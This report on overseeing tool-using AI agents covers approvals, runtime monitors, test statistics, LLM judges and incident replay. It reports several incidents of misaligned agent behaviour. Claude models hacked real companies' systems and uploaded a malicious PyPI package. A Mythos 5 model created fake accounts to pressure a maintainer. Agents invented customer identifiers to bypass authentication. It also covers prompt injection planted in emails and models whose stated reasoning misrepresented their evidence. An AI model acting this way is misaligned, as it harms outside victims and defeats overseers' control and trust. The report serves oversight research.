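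Under exact binding, an agent that discovers after approval that the lamp cost 75 dollars can't correct the action without asking again. Binding also doesn't prevent changes in the world, and may make them more dangerous because the action stays fixed while the facts change. The shop could have its software check just before payment that nobody has already refunded the order and that the policy is still the version the manager saw. If either check fails, the approval should lapse.

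A more flexible system lets the agent continue and asks again when it departs from the plan. Deciding which departures matter is difficult. For example, a different amount should stop the run, but reading the policy before the order probably shouldn't. Under Oota and colleagues' matching rule, most runs on three of the four benchmarks departed from the plan or failed to finish it, so a system that asked about every departure could interrupt most tasks.

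One way to reduce the interruptions is to have the agent judge what is important. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that looks for ambiguities before it executes a plan and asks the user about any consequential choice that is still open. At the end of its response, it reviews any material changes it made. However, this relies on the agent to recognise its own departures from the plan, and the final review may come after the action has taken effect.

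Approving limits gives the agent the most freedom. The limits can be rules, such as a maximum refund, or a sandbox, an environment that blocks access to everything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. Limits also don't guarantee that the agent is doing what the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, recommends that tools separate what an agent may do from what the user intended. It also recommends giving users separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that can't run one command may try another with the same effect.

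People who could set limits often put off the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let people without software backgrounds choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. An operator could avoid some of these repeated decisions by approving a reusable template once, or by using a formal plan language so that a program can check every branch against a rule, but someone still has to judge whether the template or rule is right.

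### Do reviewers catch bad steps?

People often fail to recognise a flawed plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. The study scored whether people trusted the sound plans and distrusted the flawed ones. Scores averaged about 0.86 on the sound plans and 0.14 on the flawed ones, which is the result we would see if people had trusted about 86% of the plans regardless of quality.

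Letting people edit the plans helped little. On the three sound plans, average quality fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, because some participants made them worse. One flawed plan combined two actions in a single step, and the agent then missed one of the transactions. Nobody who had to accept that plan unchanged got a correct result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did.

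A language model may not be good at predicting which plans will work. Oota and colleagues had one grade plans without seeing what happened next, and its grades were almost unrelated to success on ALFWorld (the correlation was never above 0.18). A plan can look complete and still fail because of something nobody knew when the agent wrote it.

Professional developers object to plans fairly often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of another system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of plans. But a rejection may mean only that the user wants a change, and these figures don't show how many approved plans were bad.

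Better tools can help reviewers ask better questions. With Waypoint, the developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary plan mode, and corrected the required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18 minutes on average instead of 8. The developers were also more willing to let the agent proceed, although they did no better on a short comprehension quiz. Felder and colleagues did not plant errors in the plans, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped developers catch more errors.

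### What repeated requests do to attention

People who receive frequent approval requests are likely to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or rushed through the review. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they may have cared less than they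 would about their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support an automated alternative. Even so, reviewers who refuse so few dangerous commands are a weak safeguard.

Many users skip approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that turns them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long record of approvals may reflect tiredness, so a tool should not treat it as permission to stop asking.

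The automated alternative is a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers, and it did not get worse as sessions grew longer. It checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so it might not catch a refund of 95 dollars that should have been 80. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and some laws may require this.

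The shop can most easily save the manager's attention by having the agent request approval only for the refund. If the agent requested approval for all three calls, the manager would reach the fiftieth request by the seventeenth customer, and two thirds of the requests would be for harmless lookups.

Fewer requests may not be enough, however. In Yan's full experiment, 113 participants supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action saw 18 requests and allowed 40% of the seven excessive actions. Those who set rules first saw about 11 requests, but approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. The groups differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear. People who have already set a rule may feel protected by it and look less closely at the requests they still receive.

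## Can rule-following be checked when the plan changes every time?

An auditor can check many rules without knowing which plan the agent will choose. The shop's rule requires a policy check before any refund, and a program can test for that in any list of tool calls, whatever their number or order. The operator can apply the test to trial runs to estimate how often the agent breaks the rule, or apply it to each call in live use and block any call that would break the rule. For rules about tool calls, blocking gives much stronger assurance. Neither method works well for rules that need judgement, such as a requirement that goodwill payments be reasonable.

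### Properties and sequences

One way to check a run is to compare it with an approved sequence of steps. Another is to test whether it has some property, such as "the policy check comes before any refund", which many different sequences share. Suppose the shop submits the lamp complaint a fourth time, and the agent pays first and reads the policy afterwards:

| Run | Calls | Similarity to run A | Has the property? |
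|---|---|---|---|
| A | `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund` (80 dollars) | 1 | Yes |
| B | `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund` (95 dollars) | 1 | Yes |
| C | `check_policy`, `get_order`, `escalate` | 0 | Yes, since it has no refund |
| D | `get_order`, `issue_refund` (80 dollars), `check_policy` | 0.33 | No |

Run D has a smaller edit distance from run A than run C does, but D is the only run that breaks the rule. An auditor who required an exact match with A's tool sequence would catch D but would also reject C.

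Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. In it, the shop's rule is

$$\Box\,(\text{refund} \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{check})$$

where $\Box$ means "at every step" and $\blacklozenge$ means "now or at some earlier step". This version has a gap. If a customer complains about two orders, the agent could check the policy for one and refund both. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a richer logic with variables and time limits. With a variable $o$ for the order, the rule becomes

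$$\Box\,\forall o\,(\text{refund}(o) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{check}(o))$$

and a time limit could also require that the check took place within the last hour, in case an employee has since edited the policy.

Run C passes only because it makes no refund. An agent that escalated every complaint would also pass every time but would be useless. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) ran into this problem in *AgentLTL* when they required every name and number in an agent's answers about code to appear in its tool results. Stricter instructions raised the larger models' pass rate, mostly because the models refused to answer. Dantas and colleagues therefore favour the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule.

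A set of rules can also be so strict that it amounts to a fixed sequence. In their main benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules for each task from one correct run, and the rules included the overall order of that run's calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer on 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Such rules suit tasks with a prescribed procedure, which these tasks had. If the shop derived its rules from run A in the same way, it would again reject run C.

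### What clean test runs prove

Suppose the agent breaks the rule on a share $p$ of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

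The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The test rules out any higher rate with 95% confidence.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day at that rate, with 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 3,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Eight clean runs, the most Khatchadourian gave any case, therefore rule out very little. (Khatchadourian's own figure for eight runs implies an upper bound of 37%, because it comes from a two-sided interval.) The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but eight runs can't show that.

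An auditor who accepts a looser bound needs fewer runs. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with certifying trained control software, about 45 runs without a violation are enough to show a violation rate below 5% with 90% confidence. If the agent breaks the rule once during the test, the auditor needs 473 runs instead of about 300 to show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeats of one complaint often aren't. Suppose the shop's 300 runs consist of 30 complaints with ten runs each. If the agent always treats a given complaint the same way, the auditor has only 30 independent observations, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran coding agents' solutions under restricted conditions, and none of the solutions that the restrictions could have affected lost its passing verdict. The upper bound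 on the rate of lost verdicts was 4.95% if the solutions were independent, but 11.29% if only the 25 underlying tasks were.

Published results of zero can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results near zero in AI developers' reports. For one result, OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task, while for another, Anthropic counted tasks, each with 30 attempts. Some reports gave a rate of 0% without the number of trials, so readers can't calculate a bound from them.

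### Succeeding every time

Developers often report the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts, written pass@k. That suits a programmer who can test several versions of a patch and keep the one that works. A shop can't issue four refunds and keep the best. The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds on $c$ of $n$ test runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

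$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. The benchmark then averages over tasks.

Suppose the refund agent handles the lamp complaint correctly on eight of ten runs. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, and 70 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 0.33. On the same data, pass@4 is 1 because any four runs include at least two successes. In real agent tests, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between the two measures.

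LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* gives a recent example from Thinkingbox, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 business workflows. The strongest model completed 65.36% of the workflows on a single attempt but only 25.25% on all 20 attempts. Like GPT-4o on customer service, it was reliable on some workflows and inconsistent on others.

Khatchadourian argues that regulated firms need pass^k, because an examiner who picks $k$ past decisions will expect the firm to reproduce all of them. For a rule the agent must never break, the relevant $k$ is the number of runs in live use. If the shop has 10,000 runs a day and wants a 95% chance of getting through a day without a violation, the violation rate must be about five in a million. The shop would need about 584,000 test runs without a violation to show that the rate is that low.

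That many runs might be affordable. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, spent about $88 on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations, including grading. At that price, 584,000 would cost about $24,000. Writing enough different complaints would be harder, since repeating the same ones adds less evidence.

An average can also hide a rare but serious violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. If they included it, an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well.

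### When test runs differ from live use

A bound from testing applies only to the kinds of requests tested. Im ran the same two models as agents for an airline and a retailer and counted forbidden writes, meaning changes to the database in cases where the policy called for none. They occurred in 19.3% of the airline conversations and 0.8% of the retail ones. Im suggests the type of request may explain the difference. The airline's policy has many conditions under which the agent must refuse, and its customers often asked for things they weren't entitled to. A shop that tested its agent mainly on valid claims could find few violations, then see many when customers sent invalid ones.

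Attackers create a larger difference. In the AgentDojo benchmark, an attacker's instructions are planted in material the agent reads, such as an email. In the recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o without defences carried out the attacker's task in 28.9% of 6,680 attacked runs. Tests that use only ordinary requests can't reveal this weakness, no matter how many are run.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what an operator has tested. The tests would cover routine work, requests outside the agent's remit, tool failures, conflicting instructions and hidden commands. For each result, the record would describe how the test setting differed from the live one. It would also list the changes that make the record invalid, such as a new model version that could alter the tested behaviour. Readers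 could then see the assumptions about how test results carry over to live use, but those assumptions could still be false. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents depend on such assumptions, which audits do not test.

### Checking each call before it runs

With a runtime monitor, the operator does not have to predict what the agent will do. Before executing any tool call, the harness sends it to the monitor, which is an ordinary program. For the shop's rule, the monitor keeps a list of orders for which the agent has checked the policy. When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor blocks the call if the order isn't on the list. It allows runs A, B and C, and stops run D at its second call, before any money is refunded.

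The monitor would do this on every run, even for plans that nobody had seen before. Its guarantee holds however often the agent tries to break the rule, provided that every refund passes through the monitor, the monitor reads each call correctly, and the shop has written the right rule.

Blocking works only for rules that a run breaks at a definite moment. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get a reply, no single call breaks it, because the agent could always reply later. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run ends. The shop could instead set a deadline for the reply, so that the monitor can raise an alarm if the deadline passes without one.

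The operator also has to decide what happens after the monitor blocks a call. Elkoussy and Perez tested two policies on seven models, with 360 runs per model for each policy. In the milder one, the monitor blocked the call and sent the agent a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This raised the average compliance score in five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.60 to 0.87, while the two models that started with the highest scores got slightly worse. The stricter policy ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three of the models scored lower under it than with no monitor. Once a run had ended, the agent could no longer correct its mistake or finish the remaining steps. Ending a real transaction halfway can also do harm, for instance if the agent has cancelled an order but not yet refunded it.

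An agent may also look for a way around the block. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check. These results come from a single study, but they show why an operator should measure completed tasks as well as blocked calls. Results look much better when only blocking is measured. AgentSpec, another system in the same review, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and added only milliseconds per rule.

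### What a monitor needs from the trace

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money, and used monitoring software to check recorded runs against them. The software flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs (95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). An operator that blocked every flagged call would interrupt a large share of legitimate work.

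Most of this trouble arose because the recordings contained no approvals, so a rule against deleting anything without approval flagged every deletion. In the banking tasks, where legitimate users also move money, the rules flagged 97% of the successful attacks and 79% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this general are suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking. The refund monitor avoids the problem because the policy check is a tool call, so it always appears in the trace.

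In 52% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 18% it fired only at that call. Either would be soon enough for a monitor that can block calls, but an alert to an employee would often come too late. Because the runs had already finished, the experiment couldn't show how the agents would have reacted to a block.

### A second language model as judge

Many operators use a language model to judge from each trace whether the agent behaved properly. This is easier than writing rules, and the model can consider things that a simple program can't. But its verdict can change from one reading to the next, and can be wrong in ways nobody can predict from a written rule, so the model is not a monitor in the sense above.

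How often a model's verdict changes depends on what it is judging. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a judge compare 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each at temperature zero, and the judge gave the same verdict all ten times for only 80% of the pairs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed when the researchers repeated an evaluation without altering anything. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at temperature 1, and with each other 76% of the time. All of these figures come from rating answers, where many cases are close.

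Judges of agent runs have been more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge read 774 runs in which an agent had left work unfinished and decided whether the agent had admitted it. All eight of the judge's readings agreed on 91.1% of the runs, and a single reading matched the majority 97.7% of the time. But an equally consistent judge reviewing the shop's 10,000 daily runs would still give about 230 verdicts a day that differed from its usual verdict. If the agent broke the rule ten times a day, those violations would be hard to find among the 230.

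A steady judge can still be wrong. Im's judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of conversations, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2%. Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. They identified 11 with forbidden writes and 55 that were correct in every respect. The table shows how several checkers did on these when they could read the full conversation:

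| Checker | Forbidden writes it passed (of 11) | Correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |

In one typical case, an agent cancelled a booking against policy. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it. When given the policy, the stronger judge caught every forbidden write but also failed most of the good conversations.

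The rule-based check had an advantage because the benchmark specified whether each task called for a change. The check only compared that with whether a change occurred. A real shop would have to work out whether each customer was due a refund, which is often the point in dispute. The check also missed 25 conversations in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time, and it would pass both run A and run B.

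Without safeguards, 11.1% of Im's conversations contained a forbidden write. Adding a language model to review each proposed write, with options to send it back or end the conversation, did not significantly reduce that share either. In one retail case, the reviewing model rejected a valid change five times because the software had cut each message to 800 characters, and the order's status, which was still pending, began at character 950. A rule-based monitor with the same truncated input would have failed too, but its programmer would have had to name the field it needed, which makes such a fault easier to find.

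Khatchadourian objects to model-based judges in audits because they add a second source of variation to the one under investigation. Khatchadourian's study instead used a fixed comparison of words and figures to check whether an agent's claims matched its evidence, and this agreed with human reviewers on 89% of 100 samples. An operator that does need a judge can at least test it on repeated readings of the same material and on cases that people have already decided. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) adds a test of whether a judge's verdict stays the same, as it should, when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning.

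### Rules that resist checking

Whether software can check a rule depends on what information the rule requires:

| Rule | What the check requires |
|---|---|
| No refund above 100 dollars | The proposed call |
| Check the policy before refunding the same order | Earlier calls in the run |
| No customer receives more than 200 dollars a month | Records of other runs |
| Refund no more than the policy allows | A policy result that software can read |
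| Every customer gets a reply | The finished run |
| Treat similar complaints alike | Several runs and a definition of "similar" |
| Keep goodwill payments proportionate | Judgement |
| Do not mislead the customer | Judgement about what the message means |

The shop's firm rule does not prevent all improper refunds. An agent could check the policy, get a result that excludes the customer's claim, and issue the refund anyway. The monitor would allow this because the calls would be in the right order. The shop can close this gap by changing `check_policy` to return a maximum refund as a number, which the monitor could compare with each payment. With a maximum of 80 dollars, the monitor would block run B.

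Intent is harder to check, because a tool call shows where money went but not why the agent sent it. The agent may be helping a customer or obeying an instruction that an attacker hid in an email. Kekatos and colleagues tried checking where the payee's details came from. Their first rule accepted any payee that had appeared earlier in the trace. By planting one extra line, an attacker could defeat this rule on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A stricter rule, which tied the payee to the lookup that produced it, stopped this attack without flagging more harmless runs. The stricter rule still doesn't check intent directly, but it is a useful substitute.

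No checkable rule can replace judgment about whether a payment is proportionate. A payment of 50 dollars might be fair to a customer whose wedding order arrived late and absurd for a delayed box of light bulbs, but a cap of 100 dollars would allow both. Fairness between customers also can't be judged from the trace of one run, since each run may look reasonable by itself. Elkoussy and Perez note that their logic cannot express rules that compare runs.

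Steps that are each permitted can also add up to something nobody would permit. For example, ten refunds of $95 to the same customer would each pass a limit of $100 per refund. A limit on the monthly total would catch this, but attackers look for combinations that the people writing the rules didn't anticipate. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their five rules on 483 recorded attacks from a benchmark called STAC, in which a series of individually harmless calls leads to a harmful one. The rules flagged the harmful step in 72% of the attacks, but gave a warning before that step in only 12%.

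Some policies are too vague for people to apply consistently. Im's two reviewers used the same policy document to judge whether the agent had complied, and at first they agreed on only 65% of conversations. After they decided to judge only the final result and ignore mistakes the agent had corrected, they agreed on 74%, still not far above chance (a kappa of 0.31). None of the four automatic checkers in the main comparison matched the reviewers' final labels better than a program that answered "compliant" every time. Im recommends turning each clause of a policy into a test on the trace where possible, and marking the clauses that remain open to interpretation. If the shop's policy says to refund delivery charges "where appropriate", a manager has to decide what that means before software can enforce it.

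## Can an incident be reconstructed if the agent does something else when rerun?

An investigator with a complete trace can establish what an agent did, even if the agent never does it again. Explaining why usually takes reruns, which give probabilities rather than a definite cause. The agent's own explanation is worth reading but can be wrong. Estimating how likely the incident was takes many fresh runs of the whole task, in conditions close to the original.

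Suppose the refund agent paid 480 dollars for the broken lamp. That was the total for order A173, which included 80 dollars for the lamp, 385 for a table and 15 for delivery. When the shop submits the complaint again, the agent refunds 80 dollars. The trace and the bank's records both show the first payment, so the second run doesn't cast doubt on it. But the agent didn't repeat the overpayment, so the shop can't explain it simply by watching the rerun.

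### Replaying a recorded run

In a replay, a program steps through the run using the stored model outputs and tool results. For the overpayment, it would work like this:

1. The program loads the input that the model received in the first round.
2. It takes the model's stored output instead of calling the model, and runs the harness's parser on it. The parser should produce the call to `get_order` that appears in the trace.
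3. It supplies the stored order details instead of querying the database.
4. It assembles the next round's input and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the trace is incomplete or someone has changed the harness since.
5. It repeats these steps until the agent's final reply. At `issue_refund`, it reads the stored confirmation and sends no money.

Replay works however inconsistent the agent is, because the model never runs. Hydari and Iqbal write the model's output in round $r$ as

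$$Y_r = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r),\, R_r\big)$$

where $S_r$ is the agent's state, $P_\theta$ gives the token probabilities of a model with weights $\theta$, $D_\lambda$ picks tokens using settings such as the temperature, and $R_r$ is the state of the random number generator. A replay needs only $Y_r$, which is in the trace. An exact rerun needs everything on the right-hand side, plus a server that rounds its numbers in the same way.

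Khatchadourian's "audit replay" is a rerun in this sense, because the model generates its output again. If the new run doesn't match the recorded one, the firm learns that its agent is inconsistent, but the record of the original decision is no less reliable than before.

### What the trace must contain

Each gap in the trace leaves a different question open:

| Record | What the shop can't tell without it |
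|---|---|
| The exact input to the model in each round | Whether the agent had the lamp's price, the order total or both |
| The model's raw output | Whether the model wrote 480 dollars or the parser misread it |
| Each tool call and its result | Whether the database returned a wrong price |
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | Whether a later rerun tests the same agent |
| Temperature, seed and other sampling settings | Whether a rerun samples tokens in the same way |
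| Permissions in force | Whether someone had removed a limit on refunds |
| Approvals, with the exact call each one covered | Whether a manager accepted 480 dollars or just "a refund" |
| The time of each event | Whether an employee changed the order before or after the agent read it |

Some of this information exists elsewhere, such as the bank's record of when the money left. But nobody else has the model's input, and a copy of the conversation is not a substitute, because on long tasks the harness replaces older history with a summary, a step called compaction. An investigator reading the full log could then see item prices that the model no longer had when it chose the payment amount.

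### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why the agent overpaid, an engineer can restore its input from just before the decision, rerun the model many times, and then repeat the reruns with one thing changed. Suppose `get_order` returned the order total in a field labelled "amount", above the prices of the individual items, and the shop suspects that this misled the agent. The engineer runs the agent 20 times from just after that call, using a dummy payment tool, and it refunds 480 dollars in six of the runs. The engineer then deletes the total, changes nothing else, and runs the agent 20 more times, and it never refunds 480 dollars.

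If the total made no difference, the six overpayments could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs with equal probability. The chance that all six would fall in the first 20 is

$$\binom{20}{6} \Big/ \binom{40}{6} \approx 0.010$$

or about 2% if we also count an equally lopsided result in the other direction. The total therefore probably does make overpayments more likely. How much more likely is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 52 percentage points.

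The shop still can't be sure that the total caused this particular overpayment. An agent that overpays on 10% of runs has about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without an overpayment, so the true rate without the total might be 10%. If the rate is 10% without the total and 30% with it, and the total never prevents an overpayment, a third of the overpayments made with the total would have happened without it, possibly including this one. The total was also not enough by itself to cause an overpayment, because the agent paid a different sum on 14 of the 20 runs that included it.

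The edit may also have had side effects, since a missing field might make the agent more careful about everything. The engineer could check by keeping the number and renaming the field to "order total". If the overpayments stop, the label was causing them.

In a rerun, unlike a replay, the agent may depart from the recorded path and make calls for which the trace has no results. The engineer then needs a copy of the order database as it was on the day of the incident, or a simulator that generates plausible results.

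### What the Claude models did

Anthropic had to answer the same questions about far longer runs, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes its investigation of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

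Anthropic first had to find the incidents among its records. In July, it reported three after reviewing 141,006 runs. That search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

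The transcripts were enough to establish most of what happened. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet by its 30th action. By action 69 it had decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and it succeeded around action 1,400. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

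Records of permissions and times also mattered. An investigator who relied on the instructions would have concluded that none of the models could reach the internet. In another incident, the test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours, and the model then attacked outsiders' systems.

Even so, Anthropic had to correct two details after publication. PyPI had removed the malicious package in under an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. It had tried to enter the others and failed.

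### Why they did it

In its July account, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The evidence was the chain of thought, in which the models regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had a similar incident in its own tests in July, was more cautious. Its researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

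Reruns gave Anthropic a way to test such explanations. The clearest results came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic restarted the run from saved points, added one piece of information at a time, and measured how often the model acted against the company:

| Added to the model's input | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
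|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing a business registered years ago | 50% | 17% |
| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none. This fits the chain of thought, in which the model openly called the company real but treated it as part of the exercise. The model seems to have acted on a mistaken assumption about its authority, which an operator could address with clearer instructions.

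Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. In reruns, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates, just before the point where the model had committed to the malicious package. The model wrote that its target might be real more often, rising from about 11% to 88% of reruns, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did. Yet when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

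The position of an edit mattered as much as its content. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the model's input, 90% of reruns stopped, compared with 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues with whatever it has been doing.

The reruns of the internal research model show why an experiment that changes a model's reasoning needs a control. In the original incident, the model recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model always stopped. But a neutral opening also raised the rate, to 14%, so the effect of the statement should be measured against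 14% rather than 5.5%.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied AISI's own incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The researchers had the harness compact the transcript into a summary just before the submission, edited the summary, and let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet. They made as many as 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

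All these reruns began many actions into the task, so the models may have been continuing earlier misconduct that remained in their input, as Anthropic acknowledges. The results support claims about what would have stopped a model at a given point, but not about why it began misbehaving.

Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but found no single one. When training Mythos 5, it had omitted some exercises that teach models to accept failure, which it now considers a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning in simulated tests. The omission is therefore a likely contributor, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it explains the incident.

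### Can investigators trust the stated reasoning?

Mythos 5's chain of thought poorly reflected the evidence it had. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly said this about roughly 1% of them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model didn't have to address the question and didn't for 27% of the results. But it described the other 72% as part of a simulation.

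Asking the agent afterwards has similar problems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. It said yes in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic promised that the operators wouldn't read the reply. The answers also depended on when Anthropic asked, so an investigator who asked only once could have got either answer. The share of yes answers peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to its plan, fell to almost zero, and then jumped to about 40% after the harness compacted the history for the second time.

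Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model's answers could contradict its actions. With enough edits to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, then carried it out when the researchers let it continue the task. Five of the other six models they tested also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause real harm. When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons often didn't support that conclusion. For example, one reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers' projects also contain one.

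Neither investigation could establish what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic tried to find out with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. But the output sometimes contains fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Stated reasoning is still useful. Anthropic trusts it and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting it. Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood their incident without it. For Opus 4.7, it pointed to an explanation that the reruns then supported. An investigator should use it to decide what to test, but should not close a case based on it.

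### Which step went wrong?

A harmful action can come long after the decision that led to it. Mythos 5 published its package more than 1,300 actions after deciding to. Someone who read only the hundred actions before publication would have seen the model struggling with practical obstacles and missed the decision.

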